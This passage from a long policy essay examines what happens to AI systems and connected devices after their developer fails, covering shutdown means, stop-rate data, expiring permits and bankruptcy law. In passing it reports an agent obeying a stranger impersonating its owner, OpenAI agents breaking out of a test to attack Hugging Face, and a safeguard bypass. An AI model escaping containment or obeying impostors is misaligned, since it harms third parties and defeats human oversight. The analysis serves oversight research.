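Parents then had to install and configure the server themselves. Embodied had no support staff left and referred them to a Reddit group and a TikTok video. *I don't Want You to Die* calls the release damage control, citing its technical difficulty, late notice and lack of support. This is a fair criticism of the company's planning, since engineers could have worked on a local mode while Embodied could still pay them, but it is less fair to the former staff who built one after the money ran out. It is unclear how many families got it to work.

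Embodied supplied OpenMoxie "as is", ruled out further updates or patches, and disclaimed any guarantee of the robot's security. Its announcement did not mention a replacement for KidFilter. A Moxie that runs on OpenMoxie is still an orphaned system because, although it can talk, nobody has a duty to fix its flaws or check whether it starts telling children something harmful. Releasing a product's code lets volunteers do both, but they can stop at any time.

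Volunteers have done less for the AI Pin. Hackaday's *Flopped Humane “AI Pin” Gets An Experimental SDK* (2025) describes PenumbraOS, which Adam Gastineau and other developers are using to turn the locked device into an experimental platform for new software. PenumbraOS is useful to hobbyists, but it does not give ordinary owners the assistant they paid for.

VanMoof's electric bicycles needed a code from the company's server to unlock, so a bankruptcy could have left riders unable to unlock them. 9to5Mac reports that the problem was solved. It was a narrower problem than Moxie's, which needed a service that could hold a conversation rather than just supply a code.

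A buyer can also rescue a product, though it may take a long time. Pear Therapeutics made apps that doctors prescribed as treatment, including reSET and reSET-O for addiction and Somryst for insomnia. In April 2023, Pear filed for bankruptcy, suspended new prescriptions and laid off most of its 200 employees, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Four buyers paid a total of $6.05 million for its assets, against debts of $32 million, BioWorld reported. One of them, Nox Health, paid $3.9 million for Somryst.

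The two addiction apps took longer to return. HLTH (2024) reports that PursueCare acquired them in December 2023 and relaunched them in October 2024, about 18 months after Pear stopped accepting new prescriptions. It is less clear what happened to patients partway through treatment in April 2023.

The review *Digital Mental Health* uses Pear to argue that a software treatment carries a different risk from a drug, because a patient's access can depend on who owns the software and whether they maintain it. A patient can finish a bottle of pills even if the manufacturer closes. Pear's failure also hurt unrelated companies. Oklahoma's Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes, became cautious about digital treatments in general, according to *Therapeutic Evaluation and Utilization Analysis of Mental Health Prescription Digital Therapeutics*.

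### Products that ran on

A solvent company can keep supporting its software for a while after deciding to close it. In September 2025 the drug company Bayer confirmed that it was leaving the market for radiology AI platforms, which hospitals use to run image-reading tools from many developers. It would close its own platform, Calantic, and end the services of Blackford, a British subsidiary it had bought in 2023. Ridley (2025), in *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector*, reports that Blackford's platform carried more than 150 applications from over 60 developers. Bayer promised to fulfill existing contracts and keep a core team during the transition. It declined to discuss a sale.

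The developers of those applications were still in business, so a hospital could lose its connection to a tool that its developer was still updating, and would then have to connect the tool some other way. Market analyst Umar Ahmed told Ridley that the two platforms accounted for nearly 10% of spending in the sector and that there were about 30 providers worldwide. Hospitals therefore had alternatives, although buyers might now wait to see which providers survived.

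Builder.ai's customers had no such transition. The British startup, which used AI to build apps for other businesses, collapsed in May 2025 after its lender took $37 million from its accounts, leaving $5 million, according to its chief executive in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The National (2025) reported that someone asked on the company's LinkedIn page what it was doing to get customers the code for finished apps they had paid for. Apps on a customer's own servers could have kept running, but those on servers that Builder.ai paid for would have needed someone else to take over the bill. One LinkedIn comment is not enough to estimate how many customers were in either position.

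Two months after Builder.ai filed for bankruptcy in the United States, it still had no administrator in Britain. BusinessCloud (2025) reported that about 200 former employees there could not claim state redundancy payments because claims required a case number issued only in formal administration. British customers who wanted code or passwords would presumably also have had trouble finding an official to ask.

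Connected products can keep running after their maker closes, as the cars of the bankrupt electric carmaker Fisker did. Products that run for years pose a security problem even if they work perfectly, because they keep requesting updates from web domains and storage addresses that their maker may have given up. Whoever registers one of these next can choose what to send back. Benjamin Harris, the head of watchTowr, compares this to buying a house and receiving the previous owners' mail, some of it from governments and militaries.

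A stranger could register disused storage addresses cheaply. Schneier's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* reports that watchTowr paid about $400 for some 150 of them, or less than $3 each, for its 2025 study, *8 Million Requests Later*. The average address received more than 50,000 requests in two months, although a few busy ones may account for most of the total.

Many of the previous owners were still operating. They included a major antivirus provider and a maker of equipment for secure remote access, The Record reports, and one address appeared in a 2012 security notice on the website of the US government's cybersecurity agency. If organizations with security staff lose track of old addresses, a company that is laying off its engineers is unlikely to do better. But the study does not show how much worse defunct companies do, because watchTowr did not set out to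 compare them with operating ones.

Amazon blocked anyone from registering those particular addresses again. Harris wanted it to block the reuse of any storage name, which would protect customers of defunct companies without requiring anything from the companies. He acknowledged that this might make it harder to move storage between accounts, as a company's buyer might want to do. The remedy is still attractive for orphaned systems because the cloud provider still exists and can apply it.

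### What buyers know about support

Shoppers could allow for some of these risks if makers said how long they would support their products. In September and October 2024, FTC staff looked for this information on the web pages of 184 connected products, from light bulbs and robot vacuums to blood glucose monitors. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the pages, or 88.6%, gave neither a support period nor an end date.

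The staff allowed three minutes per page and did not open linked manuals or contracts, so some makers may have disclosed the information in a less obvious place. A separate three-minute Google search found it for 43 of the products whose pages lacked it. Neither search found it for 120 products, or 65% of the sample. On the other hand, the sample came largely from lists of recommended products, and makers of obscure ones may well disclose less.

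Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but elsewhere on their websites, one manufacturer gave an end date in 2028 and the other said it had stopped security updates in 2021. The FTC also cites a Consumer Reports study of 21 major appliance brands, in which only three told buyers how long they guaranteed software updates.

Some newer laws require makers to set or publish a support period. This helps buyers compare products from companies that stay in business, but it does not fund the updates. Embodied could have promised five years of support in good faith and still closed when its investor withdrew.

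### How little is on record for AI

Databases of AI incidents contain little about what happens when a system is discontinued. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public, crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and controversies, as it stood in October 2025. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 contained a word such as "closure" or "withdrawal" in the field for the organization's response. After they removed cases that did not involve an AI system or in which the system had returned, 91 remained, or 4.3% of all entries. In 77 of these, the organization had already deployed the system.

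Chappidi and Singh define abandonment as an organization's decision to stop building or using an AI system, whether or not it owed anyone support. Their definition would include a hospital that drops a faulty model but not one that keeps using a model after its developer has dissolved, even though that is when someone most needs to take over maintenance.

The reasons recorded in the database also suggest that it misses ordinary business failures. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases and a shortage of resources to only four. In Chappidi and Singh's survey of people who work on AI, resource constraints came up in nine of 17 cases. The two sets are not really comparable, since most of the survey cases never reached deployment and in five of them the organization had carried on with the system. But the difference is large, and a database built from reports of controversy would likely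 miss a company that ran out of money without causing any.

The 4.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often AI products close, let alone of how many orphaned systems are in use. To count orphaned systems, a researcher would have to start with the developers that have dissolved and trace each of their customers.

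## Who can stop a system after its developer has gone

Tracing orphaned systems matters most when somebody finds a dangerous flaw in one and has to stop it. That person needs a technical means of stopping the system, the authority to do so and enough knowledge to tell when to do it. A working developer usually has all three, but once it has gone, they are split among different people or nobody has them.

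A dangerous machine may keep running if stopping it is no one's job, even when people nearby could stop it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although any of them could have pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the case and examines how law provides for halting dangerous machines and what AI changes.

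### Means, authority and knowledge

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's own program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and intervening at any one of them doesn't stop everything. Other software may still carry out the model's earlier instructions after the model stops producing output. If a deployer cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try another. None of these interventions can reverse an email or payment that the agent has already sent.

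This division is partly an advantage after a developer exits. When a developer that hosted its own model closes, the people who controlled the model and its servers leave, but the deployer, the cloud company and the electricity supplier can each still stop something. The table shows who is left in a liquidation after the staff have gone, if no buyer has appeared.

| Arrangement | Means | Authority | Knowledge |
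|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Anyone who can log in to the servers; the cloud company | Official in charge of the estate; the cloud company under its contract | Users see bad answers, nobody reads the logs |
| Server-dependent device | Remote command while the servers last, then a switch on each device | Whoever owns the device; perhaps a council, if it blocks a pavement | Owners and bystanders see single incidents, nobody sees the fleet |
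| Customer's machines | Customer | Customer | Customer sees its own cases and may never hear of anyone else's |
| Agent with accounts | Anyone with an administrator's login; the model's supplier; each outside service | Deployer for its own accounts; each service for its own platform | Suppliers and customers see odd orders, and nobody may have a full list of accounts |

The main problem with the delivery robots is the lack of a means to stop them all, since a council officer who switches off one robot leaves the other 1,999 running. The hospital with an image-reading model on its own computers has the means and the authority to stop it but may not know when to do so. Perez points out that an airline keeps engineers who can challenge an aircraft manufacturer, whereas a hospital cannot inspect a model and relies on the provider's account of it. Once the provider closes, nobody updates that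 account.

Agents may also take orders from the wrong person. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeyed emails from its developer's address would be just as vulnerable to anyone who bought the developer's lapsed domain.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

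The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, collects public reports of harm and near harm from AI systems. Perez took the 1,480 incidents it held in May 2026, set aside 80 for developing the coding rules, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. The models first coded whether AI was central to the harm. Excluding the 187 incidents where it was not left 1,213. For these, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez decided many of the disputed cases personally and settled the rest by rules fixed in advance.

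In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. In 2016, for instance, a security robot in a Silicon Valley mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez includes the incident in the 972 because the harm was already complete.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organizations, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and an automatic technical cutoff worked in only 32. A dissolved developer cannot withdraw a product, and an official order achieves little unless somebody can carry it out. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in 2023, Tesla complied by sending the cars a software update, which a carmaker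 without engineers could not have done.

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, a stop was available and somebody could have used it. In the other 632, no stop was available, though one was possible. According to Perez, in 506 of these the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make others use it. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

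For machines like the delivery robots, the pattern is reversed. Technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of 35 cases involving autonomous systems, most of them vehicles and robots. Giving a council the legal power to halt a fleet whose developer has gone would therefore probably not be enough, because the council would also need a working way to stop the robots.

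The 80% figure comes from a database of things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news, so the figure does not measure how often harmful AI systems in general go unstopped. The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

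The evidence for the split between legal and technical gaps is weaker still, because it depends heavily on one coding rule, which treats deepfakes and similar fabricated content as a legal gap. Perez calculates that reclassifying the 78 cases in which this rule settled a disagreement would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%. But Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical, which is an extreme assumption, would lower the share to 28%. The finding about autonomous systems doesn't depend on deepfakes in this way, but it rests on 35 cases and a comparison that Perez had not planned in advance.

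### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems or services: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. The survey leaves out vehicle codes and other laws on activities that now involve AI, so a city may have powers over delivery robots that aren't included in the count.

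Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can use a stop button or a similar procedure to make it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must also explain the oversight measures in its instructions. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority has the power to press the button.

This rule should still work fairly well after the provider has dissolved if the button is part of the product, because the hospital still has it. If the button works through the provider's servers, it will stop working when they shut down.

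The rules on when to stop a system are less reliable. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may create a risk. The provider writes those instructions, and nobody revises them after it has gone. The deployer must also report the risk to the provider or distributor and to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, so the report would still reach at least one recipient. For serious incidents, the Act tells deployers to inform the provider first. Perez proposes that they inform the provider and the regulator at the same time, which makes even more sense if the provider may have closed.

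In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown of an AI system to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The request can go to an organization that only uses the technology, so this power could still work after the developer has gone. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services come closest to covering a developer's exit, because they require security arrangements for ending a service and notice to users before it ends. However, both duties presumably fall on the provider, which may have no staff left by then.

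*The Law of Stop* does not discuss a developer that is insolvent, dissolved or otherwise gone. It mainly proposes requiring everyone who controls one of the six stopping points to stay able to stop the system there, and to do so when ordered. If this duty applied only to the developer, it would end when the developer did. It would remain useful afterward because it would also bind the others, under a plan that Perez wants all of them to accept before deployment.

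Perez proposes two more measures that would still work after the developer has gone. One is a manual control on physical equipment that anyone present can use without a password. The other would let a regulator order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a specified activity in an emergency, for a limited time and with prompt review.

The Conficker worm, malicious software that spread from 2008, shows why the second proposal might be needed. Security firms, domain registries and internet providers volunteered to contain it together, and one participant recalled that nobody could be forced to do anything because they would quit. Neither proposal would keep a control room open, because somebody would still have to pay for a standby team.

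### The June 2026 withdrawal

A developer that still exists can also stop a system with almost no warning. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the US government told Anthropic in a letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

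Anthropic had the means to stop the models and the government claimed the authority, but they disagreed about whether the evidence justified stopping them. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards. In a statement quoted in Lee's *What happens when your AI gets turned off?* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government's order was an export control, and a law firm's note to clients, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls it an escalation in the use of such controls. According to Perez, no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

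After training a classifier that blocked the bypass, Anthropic restored access in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again 19 days after the withdrawal, on July 1. Restoring it required engineers, computing power and a company able to negotiate with the government. If a developer had received the same order in its last week of operation, its service would probably never have come back.

For customers, the episode was a warning about depending on a hosted model. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, wrote that the possibility of losing a model at any moment made it risky to rely on one country's technology. (Lee, who quotes him, writes for ServiceNow, which sells software for managing that risk.) But the episode is weak evidence of how much harm a sudden stop does. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so few customers can have depended on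 it, and most could presumably go back to whatever they had used before.

### Stopping on exit or running on

Designers have to decide in advance what a system will do if its developer disappears. Let *S* be the one-time harm of stopping it, including whatever users lose until they find a substitute. Let *h* be the expected harm from each day it runs unattended, and *T* the number of days until somebody takes over. Leaving the system running is better only if *hT* is less than *S*.

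Suppose that halting the 2,000 delivery robots wherever they are causes $600,000 of harm through falls, blocked ramps and removal costs, while leaving them running unattended causes $20,000 of harm a day, mostly in collisions. Leaving them running is then better only if a new operator takes over within 30 days. If the robots can first park out of the way, the harm from stopping, *S*, might be only $100,000, and the limit falls to five days, so a good safe state strengthens the case for stopping early.

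For a medical device, the answer can be the opposite. Suppose 1,000 patients have adaptive brain stimulators, and harm is counted in serious injuries instead of dollars. If a sudden loss of stimulation would seriously injure one patient in 50, *S* is 20. If the unattended software causes one serious injury every 100 days, *h* is 0.01, and the limit is 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

All these figures are invented, and reliable values of *h* for orphaned AI systems would be hard to find. If the true *h* for the stimulators were ten times higher, their limit would be 200 days. An average also doesn't show the risk that one attacker exploits the same flaw in every device on the same day. *S* and *h* can also fall on different people. A restaurant loses its deliveries if the robots stop, while pedestrians bear most of the risk if the robots keep running.

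The comparison also assumes that somebody takes over. If nobody does and the system has to stop anyway, keeping it running only delays the harm *S* and adds *hT* to it. If the probability of a takeover is *p*, keeping the system running is better only while *hT* is less than *pS*. At a probability of one half, the robots' limits halve to 15 days and 2.5 days. The stimulators are different because doctors can use the delay to move patients to other treatment, which reduces the harm of stopping later.

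In practice *h* tends to rise, because researchers and attackers find flaws that nobody patches. Suppose the stimulators' *h* doubles in the first 100 days and keeps rising by the same amount each day. The total harm after *T* days is then 0.01*T* + 0.00005*T*², which reaches 20 after about 540 days, compared with 2,000 days if *h* stays constant. For robots with a 30-day limit, doubling *h* within 30 days would shorten the limit only to about 22 days. Rising risk matters most for devices that seemed safe to leave running for years.

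Shutting down a system can leave it in an unsafe state. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment, fire and explosions killed 47 people. A delivery robot whose brakes need battery power could likewise roll away if it lost power on a hill.

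### Permission that expires

A system can keep to a time limit without anyone present if its permission to run expires. Railways used a similar principle long before computers. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who ran over a detonator, a small explosive clipped to the rail as a warning, had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal. Perez describes recent proposals for AI processors that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorization.

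For the delivery robots, the scheme could work as follows. Each robot stores a permit with an expiry date, signed with a private key. Every night it requests a new one. The key holder signs only if staff are supervising the fleet and have installed the latest security fixes. The robot checks the signature and replaces the old permit. If the permit runs out, the robot completes its delivery, drives to a safe place, locks its brakes and switches off. The part of the robot that enforces this must be separate from the AI, so that the AI can't extend its own permit.

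The length of the permit limits how long an abandoned fleet can run. On the figures above, robots with a good safe state should have permits of no more than five days. When a stimulator's permit expires, the device might return to a fixed setting that doesn't need the adaptive software and alert the patient's clinic, since switching off would be the wrong response.

Some products already stop in a similar way by accident, when a license check fails or a certificate expires, but nobody chose the date with safety in mind or designed a safe state for them to enter.

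Requiring renewal creates its own danger, because if the renewal service fails for long enough, every robot stops, including those that are well supervised. With a five-day permit and nightly renewal, an outage of less than four days stops no robots. Longer permits would allow for longer outages but would also let an orphaned fleet run longer.

After a developer closes, the key that signs its systems' operating permits may end up in the bankruptcy estate. A working fleet presumably sells for more than a parked one, so the official managing the estate may be tempted to keep signing permits with nobody in the control room. The official might also sell the key to a buyer who then charges patients for each renewal.

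A solvent developer could raise prices by threatening to withhold permit renewals, and a government could use the same threat for other purposes. The June 2026 order worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models. If models on customers' own machines needed renewable permits to run, a similar order could stop those too. A system that needs no renewal is harder to stop from outside, and some customers will want one for that reason.

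One safeguard would be to divide the key among the developer, the deployer and a regulator so that any two of them could renew the system's permit. The deployer and the regulator could then keep a well-run system going after the developer closed, and neither the estate nor a buyer could stop it alone. The rules could also forbid the holders from refusing renewal over an unpaid bill. But, as Perez notes of the processor proposals, the result depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. If two holders sign automatically every week, the permit in effect never expires. Permits in the developer's software also wouldn't stop people who have already downloaded the model weights and can run them without that software.

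### Agents that nobody is watching

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, wrote about this kind of problem in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", an *Atlantic* article that Desai (2026) dates to July 2, 2024. He expanded on it that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He said people can set an agent going and forget about it, and "whoever got it started might be long gone". Somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance, much as people reserve domain names. He compared such agents to space junk, which nobody is responsible for removing and which produces more junk when it collides. He also warned that no inventory shows where people have embedded AI models or who set them up.

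Zittrain was mainly worried about the person who launches an agent, who may have no connection with the company that built it. Either or both may be gone while the agent is still running. If the launcher loses interest, the developer may still be able to stop the agent, unless the company has closed.

Zittrain's most useful remedy for orphaned agents is modeled on the limit on how many times routers may pass on an internet packet before discarding it. An agent would similarly pause after a set number of steps until a person restarted it. This works as a permit measured in steps instead of days and needs no renewal service, though someone who wants the agent to keep running could remove the limit. Zittrain also proposed labels that would let others reach the person or process behind an agent, perhaps in return for a cap on liability. A label that leads to a dissolved company would be of little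 help unless someone had taken over the company's duties.

Researchers have since developed some of these ideas. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems for reporting incidents and undoing agents' actions, which would address the emails and payments that stopping an agent cannot reverse. Kolt (2026) takes the law that governs people who act on others' behalf and applies it to AI agents. According to Perez, Kolt quotes Zittrain's question about who would have the authority to turn agents off but does not pursue it.

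Little public information is available about how to stop the agents now in use. Perez cites a 2025 review of 30 deployed agents, which found that most developers disclosed no internal safety testing and almost nothing about stop features. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI had the staff and records to investigate, so tracing an orphaned agent would presumably take longer.

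Neither Zittrain nor Perez documents a case of an agent doing harm after its developer had closed. Perez also has little data on software agents, which made up only six of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical stop. Many orphaned agents will stop once nobody pays for their model, but not all will. An owner may have paid ten years in advance, and Hyperdimensional's commentary *On the Loose* predicts that some agents will earn their own money through online gig work.

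## What insolvency law does to safety duties

When a developer becomes insolvent, people who have to raise money for its creditors take control of its servers, signing keys and robots. They could keep paying someone to supervise the systems, but that money would otherwise go to the creditors. Whether the law requires them to do so depends mainly on how a court classifies the duty to supervise. If the court treats it as a debt, whoever is owed the duty joins the other creditors and usually recovers a fraction of its value, but if the court treats it as a rule, the estate has to obey it for as long as it holds the property.

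### From filing to dissolution

American companies usually file for bankruptcy under chapter 7 or chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. In chapter 7, a trustee takes charge and liquidates the company. In chapter 11, the managers usually stay in charge while they negotiate with creditors over a plan to reorganize or liquidate the company.

When the company files for insolvency, everything it owns becomes part of the estate. For the delivery-robot company, that means the robots, the code, the domain names and the key that signs updates, but not robots it has already sold to a deployer.

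Filing also triggers the automatic stay, a freeze on lawsuits and debt collection. A deployer that paid in advance for three years of updates can no longer sue to get them. The stay has an exception for regulators, so a safety agency can still order the company to fix a braking fault and ask a court to enforce the order, but it can't use the exception to collect a fine.

The company or its trustee then decides which contracts to keep. If a support contract costs more than it earns, they can reject it. The law treats rejection as a breach, so the deployer gets a claim for damages that ranks with the unpaid bills of ordinary suppliers. (A customer that licensed the software can often keep using it, but can't make anyone maintain it.)

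Lenders with a claim on particular property get paid from that property first. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy itself, then certain wages, taxes and other favored debts, and then ordinary debts. Suppose the robot company's assets sell for $10 million and a lender with a claim on all of them is owed $7 million. If the bankruptcy costs $1.2 million and wages and taxes come to $800,000, that leaves $1 million for $20 million of ordinary debts, or five cents on the dollar. A deployer whose lost updates were worth $400,000 would receive $20,000 instead of the updates.

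A court could instead treat supervision of the fleet as a cost of the bankruptcy, which would put it ahead of wages and taxes. But supervision would cost $3.3 million, at $100,000 a month for the robots' remaining 33 months. The $3 million left after paying the lender would not cover that, even if the estate spent nothing else.

The estate can sell assets "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes them without most of the old claims against the seller. The case closes once the trustee has distributed the money. A company that liquidates does not get a discharge, the release from debts that an individual gets, so its remaining duties survive in theory, but the company is by then a shell with no money or staff, and is eventually dissolved under state law.

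### A debt or a rule?

In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered whether bankruptcy could cancel a duty to clean up pollution. William Kovacs ran an industrial waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. In 1979 he agreed to a court order to remove the waste and pay $75,000 for harm to wildlife. He did not comply, so a state court put a receiver in charge of the site, and Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy. The Court held unanimously that his cleanup duty had become a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, because the receiver had the site, Kovacs could no longer clean it himself, and the state wanted only money from him. The Court added that anyone in possession of the site still had to obey Ohio's environmental laws.

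A duty isn't a debt just because it costs money to perform, since nearly every duty does. In *United States v. Apex Oil* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld an order to clean up pollution from a former refinery in Illinois, even though Apex had been through bankruptcy two decades earlier. Apex no longer ran the refinery and would have had to pay a contractor an estimated $150 million. But the statute allowed the government to demand only a cleanup, not payment in its place, so the duty was not a debt that bankruptcy could cancel.

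By this reasoning, a developer's contractual promise of updates is a debt, because a court would normally award damages for breaking it. A statutory duty to fix a dangerous fault is more like a rule. So if a deployer and a regulator both asked the trustee for the same patch, only the regulator would have a good chance of getting it.

A public body can also weaken its own position by doing the company's work itself. If a city council clears the company's robots from its pavements and sends a bill, instead of ordering the company to remove them, it may have turned a rule it could have enforced into a debt, much as Ohio did when the receiver took over Kovacs's site.

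### When a trustee may give up hazardous property

A bankruptcy trustee may abandon property that is burdensome to the estate or worth little to it. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court limited this power. Quanta Resources had stored waste oil at sites in New York and New Jersey. The New York site held more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers, and nobody would buy the site. After the bankruptcy court let the trustee abandon it, he withdrew the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million making the site safe.

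The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not give up property in breach of a law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". The dissenters objected that Congress had written no such exception into the trustee's power to give up property. The majority called the exception narrow and said in a footnote that it does not cover speculative future violations or laws not aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm".

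Many lower courts have relied on that footnote. In *In re Smith-Douglass* (1988), for instance, an appeals court let a trustee abandon a fertilizer plant that violated environmental rules, because the danger was not immediate and the estate had no money free to fix the violations.

*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, finds virtually no bankruptcy cases on AI assets of any kind. How *Midlantic* would apply to an unattended AI system is therefore unsettled. The table assumes that some safety law covers each system.

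| System | Does the estate own it? | Is the harm identified and imminent? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots still driving with a known braking fault | Yes | Yes | Trustee must make them safe first |
| Robots stopped across curb ramps | Yes | Probably, if people have to go into the road | Trustee may have to move them |
| Web domain that supplies updates to robots already sold | Yes, the registration | Only with evidence that the robots would install a stranger's file | Trustee can probably let it lapse |
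| Image-reading model on a hospital's computers | No, only the rights in the software | Irrelevant | *Midlantic* does not protect the hospital |

Letting the domain lapse could do more damage than leaving a few robots on a pavement, but a case against it is harder to win. watchTowr's study of abandoned storage addresses would help show that machines keep requesting updates from an address after a stranger has taken it over, but a judge could still call an attack speculative until somebody has bought the domain. Renewing a domain is cheap, so a deployer would do better to offer to pay for it than to go to court.

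The assumption in the table is generous. *Midlantic* can keep an AI safety law in force during a bankruptcy only if that law already exists. New York and New Jersey had hazardous waste laws in that case, but if no law requires anyone to supervise a robot fleet, a trustee who gives it up breaks no rule.

Even a successful objection would probably only get the fleet shut down safely. Courts that apply *Midlantic* strictly mostly want immediate dangers removed, which for the robots means parking them, locking the brakes and switching them off. Those steps would not help patients with adaptive brain stimulators, whose safety may depend on years of further support.

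### Canada and Britain

Canada's Supreme Court went much further in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton* (2019), usually called *Redwater*. Redwater Energy, a small oil and gas company in Alberta, failed in 2015. Most of its wells were inactive or spent, and provincial law required it to plug them and restore the land. Grant Thornton, which administered the insolvency, wanted to sell the productive wells for the benefit of the company's lender and leave the rest behind.

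The Court held by five votes to two that the estate had to meet these duties before it paid creditors. The regulator was enforcing a public duty and would not gain financially, so it was not a creditor and the duty was not a debt. The federal provision that Grant Thornton relied on protected it from personal liability but did not release the estate. The dissenting judges thought the regulator was in substance a creditor seeking priority over the others.

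If a court applied *Redwater* to the robot company, the $3.3 million for supervision would come out of the whole $10 million instead of the $3 million left after the lender is paid. The lender would get at most $6.7 million of its $7 million, and employees and suppliers would get nothing. Lenders would presumably charge such companies more or require them to set money aside before they fail. But the ruling rested on Alberta's detailed licensing of wells, and few places license delivery robots so closely.

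English law starts from the opposite position, because section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a liquidator disclaim "onerous property". This includes unprofitable contracts and any property that is hard to sell or might oblige the company to do something burdensome. Disclaimer ends the company's rights and liabilities in the property, and anyone who suffers a loss as a result can claim for it as a creditor. In *Re Celtic Extraction* (1999), the Court of Appeal allowed liquidators to disclaim waste management licenses and the duties that came with them. The court did not think the "polluter pays" principle meant that an insolvent polluter's unsecured creditors should pay.

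Scottish liquidators have no such statutory power. In 2013 Scotland's Court of Session held that the liquidators of Scottish Coal could not give up its opencast mines or the environmental duties attached to them. A council with stranded robots might therefore do better in Scotland than in England.

### The statute on car recalls

Under U.S. law, a carmaker that files for bankruptcy under chapter 7 or 11 must still carry out safety recalls, which includes notifying owners and fixing the defects (*Recall obligations and bankruptcy of a manufacturer*, 49 U.S.C. § 30120A). A 2014 edition of the U.S. Code mentioned only chapter 11, which would have left out a carmaker that went straight into liquidation under chapter 7.

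Under the section, recall duties remain rules that the company must obey, but they also count as a claim of the US government, with priority over other claims. This combination is sensible because a rule is of little use once the company has no staff to follow it, and money from a priority claim can pay someone else to do the work. The section applies equally to what the manufacturer does before and after it files for bankruptcy.

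But a priority claim can be paid only from the money available, and the government's general priority has not usually ranked ahead of a lender's earlier claim on particular property. The section also covers known defects and doesn't require anyone to keep looking for new ones. It applies to makers of motor vehicles and their equipment, and the law defines a motor vehicle as one built mainly for public streets, roads and highways. That probably excludes robots built for sidewalks.

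### Fisker

The electric carmaker Fisker filed for chapter 11 bankruptcy in June 2024. Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company* estimates that about 11,000 owners of the Ocean, Fisker's only model on the market, were left without support. According to Electrek, nearly every part of the car, from the brakes to the door locks, periodically had to contact Fisker's servers.

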